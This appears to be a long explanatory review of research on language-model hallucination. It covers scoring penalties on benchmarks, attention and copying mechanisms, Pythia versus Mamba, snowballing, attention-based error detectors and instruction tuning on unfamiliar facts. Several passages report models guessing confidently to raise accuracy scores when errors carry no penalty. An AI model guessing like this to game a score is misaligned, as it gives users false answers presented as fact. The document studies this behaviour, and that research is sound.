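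Ranking models by accuracy can favor a model that gives more false answers. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it gave more than three times as many false answers. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini that errors carried no penalty and it should make its best guess, it stopped declining almost entirely. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, and its error rate to 76.7%. Only about one in eleven of the additional answers was right, so it had mostly been declining questions that it couldn't answer.

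The usual remedy is to take points away for errors. Let t be the confidence below which a model ought to abstain. If a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points, a guess with probability p of being right is worth

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (the preprint misprints it as 2), and the guess with a 30% chance is now worth 0.3 − 0.7 × 3, or −1.8. Abstaining is still worth 0. Several exams for people work like this, among them India's JEE and, in earlier years, the American SAT.

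### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues credit the idea of penalising wrong answers to earlier work. Their own proposal is to state the penalty in the question, which they call an open rubric or, in the preprint, an explicit confidence target. For example, a prompt could include the rule that a right answer earns 1 point, an error loses 3 and "I don't know" earns 0. They want developers to add these instructions to the tests that already dominate leaderboards, since specialised hallucination tests have attracted little attention.

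Stating the penalty for wrong answers in the test matters because the right amount of caution depends on the use. A wrong guess about an acronym does less harm than a wrong guess about how many people a lift can carry. When the test states the penalty, one model can score best at every penalty by adjusting how often it answers. Otherwise, a model that answers less often scores best at some penalties, and one that answers more often scores best at others.

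For the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA with a simple method of reducing hallucination. A model answers each question twice, then judges whether the answers agree. It gives the first answer if they do and abstains otherwise. The table shows the results when the question didn't mention the scoring. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

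| Model | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, with check | Net score, normal | Net score, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 43 | 52 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 5 | 28 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 2 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 7 | 14 |

The check improved every model's net score but lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would have dropped it. With an open rubric, the check helped at every penalty, including zero, but the improvement at zero came from a different method. Abstaining is pointless when errors carry no penalty, so in that case Kalai and colleagues had the model pick the better of its two answers instead.

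In the same data, the accuracy of Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok rose by a point at most when the models were told that there was no penalty for errors and to make their best guess. These three had evidently been answering ordinary questions that way already. Claude's accuracy rose from 37% to 46%, so it had been withholding some answers.

The models changed their behavior when the question stated a penalty, and in all but one case they abstained more as the penalty increased, but not nearly enough. Without the consistency check, all four had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9 points, so they would have scored higher by refusing every question. This is hard to explain with a theory about incentives, because the question stated the incentive. A defender of the theory can reply that developers had never trained the models under such rules. The models may also have been unable to distinguish their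 good guesses from their bad ones, in which case better scoring would not be enough.

Kalai and colleagues also concede that real users rarely say how serious a mistake would be, so a test without a stated penalty is closer to ordinary use. They acknowledge, too, that sorting answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" excludes useful hedges such as "probably in the autumn".

### How current models do when errors cost points

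Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, has used a penalty of this kind since November 2025. Its AA-Omniscience test consists of difficult questions from business, law, health and other fields. A model gains a point for a right answer, loses one for a wrong answer and gets nothing for declining. According to Artificial Analysis (2025), all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones when the test launched, and the leader, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored only slightly above 0.

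Scores have risen a great deal since. The leader in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. At its highest effort setting, it gets 79% of the questions right and has a net score of 67, so it gets about 12% wrong. The questions are harder than before, because in October Artificial Analysis removed the ones that had become too easy.

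Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to get right. Fable 5.2 answered 12% of all questions wrongly, which gives it a hallucination rate of roughly 57%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rates, at 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8%. A model that knows little can keep this rate low by declining nearly every question, so the rate measures restraint and is a poor guide to knowledge.

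Which model is best depends on the penalty for errors. If the penalty were 3 points instead of 1, Fable 5.2's score would fall to about 43, and a model with a hallucination rate of 4% could match it by answering only half of the questions correctly.

Newer models don't always guess less. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of the questions correctly, up from 65.4% for Fable 5, while its hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. Right and wrong answers each rose by about 1.8 percentage points as a share of all questions, so the net score stayed the same. With a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, the newer model would have scored 3.6 points lower than Fable 5. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 reports the same pattern, with fewer abstentions, more right answers, more wrong ones and a slightly lower net score. This is expected, since Fable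 and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* describes a similar change in another Claude model, whose hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50% because it answered more often when uncertain.

By contrast, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, against 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that its accuracy was 4 points higher. Developers can therefore reduce guessing without losing accuracy, at least when the new model has also learned more facts.

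Developers' own figures can be very different. OpenAI's launch post for Astra gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, down from 12.2%, which The Next Web (2026) repeated. That is less than a tenth of the rate Artificial Analysis measured on a different test. OpenAI changed the figure after publication, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026). A spokesperson told Fortune that most evaluations have noise "within a few percentage points", which is nearly as large as the 4.2% rate itself.

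Short quiz questions also miss some errors that matter to the public. Full Fact staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and graded the answers by hand for *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from the organisation's chatbot benchmark. The questions ranged from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central falsehoods on the sensitive topics. But some answers presented outdated information as current, or gave a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere.

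The singleton rate can't explain mistakes like these. A benefit rate may appear in thousands of documents, all correct when written, and still be wrong today. The theorems assume that each question has one fixed answer and that the training text gives it correctly.

### Do test scores shape training?

The second half of the argument depends on the claim that developers in effect optimise for benchmark scores when they choose their data, architectures and algorithms. Kalai and colleagues assert this but don't test it. The claim is plausible because Google and OpenAI both publish results on several of the ten tests when they release a model, and it is hard to persuade a company to adopt a method that lowers those results.

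Reinforcement learning can encourage guessing more directly. If the program that checks answers in RLVR gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, "I don't know" earns no more than a wrong answer. As on an exam, a guess might earn a point, so the algorithm will favour guessing whether or not anybody looks at a leaderboard.

But recent models only partly fit this view. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it was less accurate than o4-mini on SimpleQA, and with Astra it cut guessing sharply while most tests were still graded in the old way. Anthropic already counts errors against its models. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of one of its spring 2026 system cards, gives right answers minus wrong answers as the key measure on factual questions. Yet the company's next models guessed more. This may be partly because a one-point penalty still rewards any guess that is more likely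 to be right than wrong, and about half of Fable 5.1's extra answers were right.

The experiment on four models can't settle the matter, because Kalai and colleagues changed only the prompts and scoring of models that were already trained. A direct test would train two copies of the same model, one rewarded only for accuracy and the other penalized for errors, and compare how often each guesses on questions that mention no penalty.

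## The view that attention retrieves without checking

The explanations so far concern what a model learns from its training. Another attributes false answers to how a transformer computes them. On this view, attention retrieves whatever is associated with the current token, and no step checks whether it is true. A weakness in the design would then remain even with cleaner training text and better tests. The view might also explain high-confidence errors, which the theory of guessing does not explain.

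### The attention formula

The attention part of each layer contains several heads that work in parallel (32 in Mistral-7B). Write x_j for the list of d numbers that represents token j when it enters a layer. In a simplified version of the notation that Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) use in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, one head adds the following to the list for the current token, i:

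$$\sum_{j\le i} A_{ij}\,x_j W_V W_O$$

$$A_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m\le i}e^{s_{im}}},\qquad s_{ij}=\frac{(x_iW_Q)\cdot(x_jW_K)}{\sqrt{d/H}}$$

The four W's are tables of numbers set during training. Multiplying x_i by W_Q gives the current token's query, and multiplying x_j by W_K gives token j's key. The score s_ij is high when the query and key match. Dividing by the square root of d/H, where H is the number of heads in the layer, keeps the scores from growing just because the lists are long. Softmax then turns the scores into weights, A_ij, which add up to 1. The condition j ≤ i limits the head to the current token and those before it. W_V and W_O determine what information about token j the head passes on, and the weight A_ij determines how much.

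If one earlier token has a score of 3 and ten others have a score of 0, the first gets a weight of e³/(e³ + 10), or about 0.67. "Sydney", in a sentence that wrongly calls Sydney the capital of Australia, would get the same weight as "Canberra" would with the same score.

The attention formula has no built-in check for truth, and neither do the feed-forward parts, but the formula doesn't prevent a model from learning one. The list x_j holds whatever earlier layers have computed about token j, which could include a sign that the claim is false. Training could then set W_K so that such tokens get low scores.

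### Recalling a stored fact

Geva and colleagues studied how the older models GPT-2 and GPT-J complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the answer is "Apple". Early feed-forward parts add many facts about the subject to the list for the subject's last token. In GPT-2, for example, the list for "Iron Man" comes to favour words such as "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". Information about the relation ("is owned by") then moves to the last token of the sentence. In the upper layers, attention heads there use the relation to extract the matching answer from the subject's list.

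The researchers tested this account by disabling parts of the network. When they blocked attention from the last token to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60%. Cancelling the early feed-forward updates in GPT-2 removed about 88% of the subject-related words from the subject's list, while cancelling attention updates removed less than 30%. But attention usually extracted the answer. In 68.2% of the sentences, at least one attention update already had the final answer as its top word, compared with 31.3% for feed-forward updates.

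This view might apply to the birthday question. "Was born on" is normally followed by a date, and if the model has stored none for Adam Tauman Kalai, attention might retrieve a weakly associated one. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) proposes a general account of this kind, and is one of several works that treat errors as faulty associations. In its example, a mention of "Lion King" strengthens the model's association with "Elton John".

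But Geva and colleagues looked only at sentences that the models completed correctly, so their results don't show what happens when a fact is missing (some models do have internal signals that a name is unknown). The roles of attention and feed-forward parts also vary between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that early feed-forward parts play a key role in storing facts in GPT-style models, but that models based on Qwen rely more on attention. If a model has stored a false fact, or hasn't stored the fact at all, the fault lies in what it learned, whichever part does the extracting.

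### Copying from the prompt

Answers can also come from the prompt. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a pair of heads that continue a repeated sequence. Suppose a prompt contains "Adam Tauman Kalai" and later "Adam Tauman", and each name is a single token. A head in an early layer adds to each token some information about the token before it, so the list for "Kalai" records that it follows "Tauman". In a later layer, a second head, called an induction head, has a query from the second "Tauman" that matches this record. The induction head therefore puts most of its weight on "Kalai" and raises that token's logit.

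Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by testing them on repeated sequences of random tokens. The heads copy this text too, so the copying doesn't depend on the text being true or even meaningful. In small models, disabling the heads removes much of the model's ability to use earlier text, which is strong causal evidence that the heads contribute to it. For large models, the evidence is mostly correlational. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the mechanism is more complex in larger models, but the principle is the same.

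Models can copy meaning as well as exact wording. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found attention heads that copy whole words rather than single tokens. When they disabled the token-level heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied exactly. A model could presumably use the word-level heads to repeat a false claim from its prompt in new words.

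Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) provide the best evidence that particular heads spread false information, in *Overthinking the Truth*. They gave models up to 40 solved examples of a classification task, such as labelling the sentiment of a sentence, and then a new case. Over 14 tasks, GPT-J's accuracy averaged 65.5% when the examples had correct labels and 37.4% when the labels were consistently swapped. Disabling the attention heads in the later layers raised accuracy with swapped labels to 47.6%, while disabling the feed-forward parts of those layers raised it only to 38.0%. Removing just five heads, about 1% of the total, narrowed the accuracy gap between correct and swapped labels by 38.9% on average and barely affected accuracy with correct labels.

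The effect did not hold in GPT-NeoX, a larger model, where disabling the late heads slightly lowered accuracy with swapped labels. Copying also may not have been an error, since a model that sees 40 examples with the same swap could reasonably continue the pattern. Removing such heads may also do harm, because *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) found that similar heads help models with useful tasks, such as working out a cipher from examples.

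### Pythia and Mamba

If attention causes these errors, a model without it should make fewer of them. Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) tested this in *From Architecture to Output* by comparing two families of base models, Pythia and Mamba. Pythia models use attention. Mamba models are state-space models, which update a fixed-size memory with each token instead of comparing the token with all the earlier ones. Both families were trained on the same collection of text, the Pile, and split it into tokens in the same way, so Sadi and colleagues could form five pairs, each with a Pythia and a Mamba model of roughly equal size.

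Sadi and colleagues first asked the largest pair of models, with 2.8 billion parameters each, 200 rare-fact questions from SimpleQA. Each model answered 3 correctly, and both gave false answers to 182 of the questions. The researchers conclude that removing attention doesn't change how often models fail to recall rare facts, though they acknowledge that scores this close to zero could hide a smaller effect.

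They then chose 111 facts, mostly national capitals, currencies, chemical symbols and famous books' authors. They planted a false version of each, such as "The capital of Australia is Sydney", among unrelated true sentences. The texts had 9 or 31 lines, and the false line came first, in the middle or last, which made 666 items for each model. They also asked each model for each fact without any text, to see whether it knew the fact.

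| Parameters (Pythia / Mamba) | Facts known without the text, of 111 (Pythia / Mamba) | Falsehood repeated, of 666 (Pythia / Mamba) |
|---|---|---|
| 160M / 130M | 5 / 15 | 312 / 271 |
| 410M / 370M | 41 / 54 | 646 / 427 |
| 1B / 790M | 27 / 97 | 653 / 542 |
| 1.4B / 1.4B | 83 / 105 | 648 / 186 |
| 2.8B / 2.8B | 95 / 103 | 650 / 566 |

In the largest pair of models, only Pythia repeated the falsehood on 90 items, and only Mamba did on 6. Four attention models from other families, with up to 3 billion parameters, repeated the falsehood on nearly every item. When the Mamba models didn't repeat it, they mostly gave the true answer.

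Sadi and colleagues tested whether Mamba repeated fewer falsehoods than Pythia only because it failed to retrieve the false line. They planted true statements of facts that a model had been unable to recall. With 31-line texts, Mamba-2.8B then answered 7 of 8 questions correctly and Mamba-790M answered all 14, so both could retrieve a line from the text. The smallest models often couldn't, and the researchers don't interpret that pair's results. The gap between Mamba and Pythia also remained when the researchers counted only facts that both models in a pair could recall, so a difference in recall doesn't fully explain it. In the longer texts, Pythia-2.8B repeated 264 of 279 falsehoods about such facts, and Mamba-2.8B repeated 210.

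These controls are useful, but they are weakest at 1.4 billion parameters, where the gap is widest. Mamba had only 6 unknown facts to test its reading on at that size, and it got 4 right. Mamba-370M got 43 of 57 right. Sadi and colleagues acknowledge that a line may also be harder to read when it competes with a stored fact. *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (2025) cites findings that Mamba models lose information over long texts and that a token's influence on them falls exponentially with distance. The results partly fit this. Mamba-2.8B repeated 93.7% of the falsehoods in 9-line texts but 76.3% in 31-line texts, while Pythia's rate fell only from 99.7% to 95.5%. Simple forgetting can't fully explain the drop, however, because in the longer texts Mamba repeated the false line more often when it came first (79.3%) than when it came in the middle (63.1%).

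The variation across model sizes is a bigger problem for the claim about attention. Mamba's repetition rate was 28% at 1.4 billion parameters and 85% at 2.8 billion. These two models have the same design, yet their rates differ far more than those of Mamba-2.8B and Pythia-2.8B. Whatever caused Mamba's jump could also account for some of the gap between the families. Pythia and Mamba also differ in their training settings and in other parts of their layers, so Sadi and colleagues attribute the effect to the model family, not to attention alone.

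The table also complicates the finding about recall. Both families were equally bad at recalling rare facts, but Mamba was better at recalling familiar ones. Without any text, Mamba recalled more of the 111 facts than Pythia at every size, and the 790-million-parameter Mamba recalled 97 while Pythia-1B recalled 27.

The prompt told the models to answer using only what the text said, and the question began "According to the text", so "Sydney" was the right answer. Pythia's answers followed the instructions, while Mamba's true answers did not. The experiment therefore measures whether a model relies on the prompt or on stored knowledge, but it doesn't show that Pythia would mislead somebody who simply asked for the capital of Australia.

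Finally, a state-space model like Mamba has no built-in check for truth either, so the lack of one can't explain why it repeated fewer falsehoods. A more likely reason is that attention is better at copying exact details from earlier text, which is useful unless those details are false.

### How much depends on the prompt

Even among models that all use attention, there are large differences in context deference, which means repeating a claim from the prompt that contradicts the model's stored knowledge. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested 31 such models with prompts that state a false capital and then ask for the capital, without telling the model to rely on the text. Pythia-2.8B, which had repeated 97.6% of Sadi and colleagues' falsehoods, gave the false capital only 29% of the time. When a passage about plant cells separated the false statement from the question,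 the figure rose to 93%.

The same passage made some other models up to 39 percentage points less likely to repeat the falsehood. The wording of the question mattered even more, changing the share of answers from memory by 95 points in one Qwen3 model. All these models use attention, so having it doesn't by itself determine how much a model relies on its prompt.

Larger commercial models also follow false statements in the prompt. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave five models a single false sentence followed by a question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. Many of the 450 questions were obscure, and if a model hasn't learned who directed a forgotten film, using the answer in the prompt is reasonable. But four of the five models gave the false answer at least 94% of the time even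 on the best-known third of the facts.

The models followed the false sentence less often when the prompt changed. When Claude gave its own answer before being shown the false sentence, it switched 85.1% of the time. When the prompt included "Use your own knowledge", the five models gave the false answer in 6 to 71% of cases. So the false sentence hadn't erased what the models had learned. They had responded as if the user wanted them to use it, which is often sensible, since people paste documents into chatbots to give them new information.

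A model can also fail to use a correct statement in its prompt. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts that assigned "apple" to one label and "banana" to another, with filler text in between, and then asked for the first value. With 256 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B usually answered incorrectly. Yet when it picked the wrong word, a simple classifier could recover the right one from the model's last layer 74% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance.

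The researchers then copied internal activity from successful runs into failed ones, layer by layer. In the late layers of three model families, attention tended to restore the right word and feed-forward parts tended to corrupt it. The puzzles were artificial and the models small, but the results suggest that attention is not always at fault when a model misuses its prompt.

### Commitment to an early error

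A model's own words become part of the text it continues from, so a model that starts with a false statement may go on to invent support for it. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) called this snowballing in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions that take several steps to work out, such as whether a number is prime. Both models nearly always began with "Yes" or "No", before doing the work, and then justified the answer. GPT-4 wrongly said that 9,677 isn't prime and offered 13 × 745 as a factorisation, which equals 9,685.

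Zhang and colleagues then asked the same model about each false claim from these justifications in a new conversation. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%. The models could apparently have avoided many of these errors if they had not first given a wrong answer. However, every claim in this check was false, so a model that generally tended to reply "No" would also have done well.

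In their second study, Sadi and colleagues corrected the early error directly. They asked three instruction-tuned models 200 SimpleQA questions and selected 111 answers in which later claims built on an initial wrong fact. For example, asked who developed Japan's first arc lamp, GPT-OSS-120B named the wrong engineer and then added an employer and a city for the demonstration. The researchers replaced the wrong name with the right one, Ichisuke Fujioka, and let the model continue.

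Across the answers, this correction cut the share with later errors from 92.5% to 48.1%. The drop is weaker evidence for snowballing than it seems, because later errors were about as common when the researchers replaced the first wrong fact with a different wrong one, such as the invented answer "Shoichi Tanaka". Among the 97 answers in which the model didn't refuse to continue after either change, 45% had later errors after the right fact and 39% after the new wrong one, a difference chance could easily explain. When asked the question again on its own, the models gave the right answer in only 2 of 111 cases.

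So these models had no suppressed knowledge that the correction could make available. Perhaps any new name interrupts the account the model was generating. Selection may also explain part of the drop, since the researchers chose answers in which the model had already built on its error, and almost any change to such an answer could reduce the false claims that follow.

The two studies are compatible because they used different kinds of questions. GPT-4 could check whether 13 divides 9,677, but hardly any model in Sadi and colleagues' study could correctly name who built the arc lamp. An early mistake can lead a model to assert things it would otherwise reject, but only if it has the information needed to reject them. For rare facts, the first error and the later ones may all come from the same lack of information.

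Snowballing also depends on when the model gives its answer. When Zhang and colleagues told the models to think step by step, the models made no errors on one of the three question sets and far fewer on the other two, although mistakes in the reasoning could still lead to others. Neither study shows that attention is responsible. Mamba, which doesn't use attention, also generates one token at a time and continues from its own output, and neither group tested whether it snowballs less.

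### What attention patterns reveal about errors

Even if attention doesn't cause an error, it may help to detect one. Van Dijk (2026) measures how concentrated each head's attention is in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*. If a head distributes its weights P over T tokens, the measure is

$$D = \ln T - H(P)$$

where H(P) is the entropy of the weights. Equal weights on eight tokens give zero, and putting all the weight on one of them gives ln 8, about 2.08. Van Dijk averages this over the answer for every head and trains a simple classifier to predict from the averages whether the answer is right. On trivia questions, the AUROC was about 0.84 for each of three small models.

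The signal is spread across many heads rather than confined to a few faulty ones. When van Dijk withheld the 50 most informative heads from the classifier, its AUROC rose slightly, from 0.858 to 0.872. No head was useful in all three models. Attention to the prompt alone, before the model had written anything, gave an AUROC of 0.77, so some of the signal may reflect which questions are hard. Van Dijk doesn't claim that the patterns cause errors.

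The patterns also mean different things in different models. In *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs*, Jalilifard, Rocha and colleagues (2026) found that wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B were associated with attention spread more widely over earlier tokens. In Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B, wrong answers were associated with tokens putting more weight on themselves, while most Llama and Mistral heads showed the reverse. Their method can't distinguish between a model lacking the fact and failing to use its context. *Role-Break in Attention Heads* (2026) reports similar reversals in models that answer questions about images, where even heads within one model can show opposite patterns.

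These detectors may help flag doubtful answers, but they don't show which part of the model to repair. Missing knowledge could disturb attention in many heads at once, and the unusual patterns would then be an effect of the problem rather than its cause.

### What attention can be blamed for

Correct answers and errors both pass through attention. The correct answer "Canberra" reaches the output through the same heads, feed-forward parts and softmax as the error "Sydney". Some writers argue that attention must be a cause of hallucination because every error passes through it, but by that reasoning each of these components would be equally to blame. Sadi and colleagues reject the argument for this reason. Experiments can't support the argument, because no result could count against it.

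A real test must change only attention and measure whether false answers become rarer without losing true ones. Halawi and colleagues came closest by removing five attention heads, and their result indicates that attention is partly responsible for GPT-J copying false examples. The comparison of Pythia and Mamba suggests that attention also plays a part with false statements in a text, but the two models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to be conclusive.

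Copying could well lead a model to assign high probability to a false answer, since several heads may raise the logit of the same token. However, Sadi and colleagues recorded which answers the models gave, but not how probable they were. Copying also can't explain a false answer when the prompt contains no falsehood to copy. The question about knuckle-cracking doesn't state the myth as a fact, and the question about Kalai's birthday contains no date. Attention may still help the model recall a myth or produce a guess in such cases.

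Training also changes how much a model relies on its prompt. Fouilhé and colleagues compared base models with later versions of the same models. When the prompt stated a false capital, the instruction-tuned versions of Ministral-3 gave the memorised capital 41 percentage points more often than the base versions, while further training made Qwen3 models give it 10 points less often. Training changed only the numbers that go into the attention formula. Fine-tuning may also weaken a model's attention to names.

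## The view that instruction tuning teaches models to answer what they do not know

Instruction tuning might explain guesses that copying can't, such as DeepSeek-V3's three dates for Kalai's birthday. The people who write the example replies know the answers or look them up, but the model trained to imitate them may not have stored the same facts.

Leo Gao's *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021) made an early version of this argument ("behavior cloning" is training by imitation). John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, developed it in a 2023 talk, which The Decoder summarised. Suppose a tuning example asks for the genre of Star Wars and gives the reply "Sci-Fi". The base model has already stored this fact, so it learns to state facts it has stored. Another example asks for the spin-off film about Han Solo and gives the reply "Solo", but the film wasn't in the pretraining text. The reply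 is true, but the model hasn't stored that fact, so it can learn from the example to produce a film title anyway.

Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, set out the argument in more detail. He applied it only to questions that a model has to answer from its own knowledge, not to summaries or fiction. If a training answer contains a fact the model lacks, the model may memorise that one question and answer, which Goldberg considered harmless but not very useful, or it may generalise from the example and learn to make things up. Developers can't easily avoid such examples because they don't know which facts the model has. The problem is worse when they train a small model on a larger one's answers. The small model may learn to make things up when the answers contain facts that only the large model knew, and to decline questions it could have answered when the large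 model couldn't.

The argument assumes that the example replies contain facts the base model lacks, and that tuning does not simply add those facts to its knowledge. Readers of Goldberg's post doubted the second premise, since training on the Han Solo example should make "Solo" more likely next time, which is what the developer wants. The argument also assumes that the model has some internal sign of whether it knows an answer, because otherwise no set of examples could teach it when to abstain. Schulman thought that models had such a sign, at least for simple questions.

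Another reader objected that OpenAI's InstructGPT paper had found fewer hallucinations after instruction tuning. That result is weaker evidence against Goldberg's view than it appears, because it came from tasks in which the answer should rely on a supplied text, which Goldberg had excluded from his argument. But he offered no experiment of his own.

### What happens when a model learns new facts

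Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, ran the experiment that most later work builds on. They first tested what their base model, Google's PaLM 2-S, already knew. For each question they wrote ten prompts with different solved examples, and for each prompt they took the greedy answer and 16 random samples, 170 answers in all. A fact was "highly known" if every greedy answer was right, "maybe known" if only some were, and "weakly known" if only random samples were right. If all 170 answers were wrong, it was "unknown". For example, the founder of Science of Mind (Ernest Holmes) was highly known, and the location of Benedict (Hubbard County) was unknown. About 36% of the facts were unknown.

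They then tuned copies of the model on 6,142 questions each, varying the share of unknown facts from none to all. The test questions were about other people and places, so the model had to answer them from what it had learned in pretraining.

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Accuracy on held-out questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the tuning set, when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. Up to that point, removing the unknown examples made almost no difference. With longer training, the unknown examples lowered accuracy, as the table shows for three of the tuning sets. After 50 passes, the model could reproduce every answer in its tuning set.

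| Tuning set | All test questions, at peak (%) | All test questions, after 50 passes (%) | Highly known facts, at peak (%) | Highly known facts, after 50 passes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known facts only | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Maybe known facts only | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Unknown facts only | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

A model that had memorised only new facts during tuning wrongly answered 44% of the questions that the base model had always answered correctly. The best tuning set consisted of facts that the base model sometimes got right, apparently because training on them taught the model to retrieve other facts of that kind.

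Gekhman and colleagues summarised all their runs with a linear equation:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here k is the share of the tuning set made up of known examples the model has learned, and u is the share made up of unknown examples it has learned. When half of the set is unknown, learning that half should lower accuracy by about 4 points, and accuracy did fall from 43.0% to 38.8%. The share of unknown facts may not be the only thing that matters, since Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found more harm when every fact of one kind was new.

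Learning unknown facts also lowered accuracy on kinds of questions that weren't in the tuning set. A model tuned on where places are located got worse at naming the founders of companies. Gekhman and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned to give answers that weren't based on what it knew.

But the experiment didn't measure whether tuning makes a model more willing to guess. The models got nearly all the unknown test questions wrong with every tuning set, so the differences in accuracy come from facts that the base model knew. The results show that memorising new facts damages recall of old ones, which Goldberg hadn't expected. Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the model had lost the old facts or merely failed to produce them.

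### Where the guesses come from

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, looked at guessing directly, using Llama 2 7B. Their idea is that a model can reduce its training penalty on an unfamiliar question without learning the answer, by learning what the replies to unfamiliar questions are usually like. The best it can do while ignoring the question is a "blind guess":

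$$P_{\text{blind}} = \arg\min_{P}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{unfamiliar}} -\ln P(s_i)$$

where s_i is the reply in tuning example i. As with the knuckle myth, the lowest penalty comes from matching how often each reply occurs, here among the unfamiliar examples. Kang and colleagues predicted that the model would fall back on this same guess when it later met an unfamiliar question.

They tested this by tuning two models on multiple-choice questions. For the first model, the right answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. For the second, the answers to familiar questions were spread evenly, but the answers to unfamiliar ones were always B or C. On new questions, both models favoured the right letter when the question was familiar. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached an even spread over the four letters, and the second model's approached half B and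 half C.

Using trivia questions, the researchers replaced the answers to unfamiliar tuning examples with "I don't know". As questions became less familiar, the tuned model said "I don't know" more often, whereas a model tuned on the true answers gave more wrong answers. To check that this wasn't just the effect of seeing the phrase, they tuned another model with the same number of "I don't know" replies placed at random. That model abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

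This is good evidence that models have some sign of what they know and that tuning can attach a response to it. It also fits the birthday case, because a model will give a date for an unknown birthday if the unfamiliar examples in its tuning set all have definite answers. But a blind guess, like a base model's guess, gives each date a low probability. This mechanism therefore explains why a false answer is worded plainly better than it explains why token probability rises after instruction tuning.

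Goldberg proposed reinforcement learning as a remedy, because made-up answers would get bad scores. Kang and colleagues found that its effect depends on the reward. When a right answer earned 2 points and errors and abstentions each lost 3, the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining lost no points, it abstained on them. Under that second scheme, guessing had a better expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right was above 60%.

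### Damaged recall

Learning new facts could lower a model's accuracy on old ones because the model has learned to make things up, because it has run out of capacity, or because the new facts interfere with similar old ones. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, tried to distinguish between these explanations. They first reproduced the earlier result on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. In the smallest Qwen model, accuracy on well-known facts outside the tuning set peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned 8,000 unknown facts. When they left out the unknown facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

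They then made up places and assigned each one to a real country. Some had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned every new fact in both sets. Its accuracy on real places fell by 39 points with a million city-like names, but by at most 4 points with a million codes. If the model had run out of capacity, the codes should have reduced its accuracy as much as the names did.

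Names that were partly code fell in between. With 10,000 new facts, accuracy fell by 2.1 points for pure codes, 3.8 and 7.2 for the two mixtures, and 10.3 for city-like names. The order matches how closely the base model's internal representations of the invented names resembled those of real cities. Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of memory. When the model learns a new fact, the score of answer y for an old subject changes by

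$$\Delta = \eta\,\bigl[u_y\cdot(u_{\text{new}}-\bar u)\bigr]\,\bigl(k_{\text{new}}\cdot k_{\text{old}}\bigr)$$

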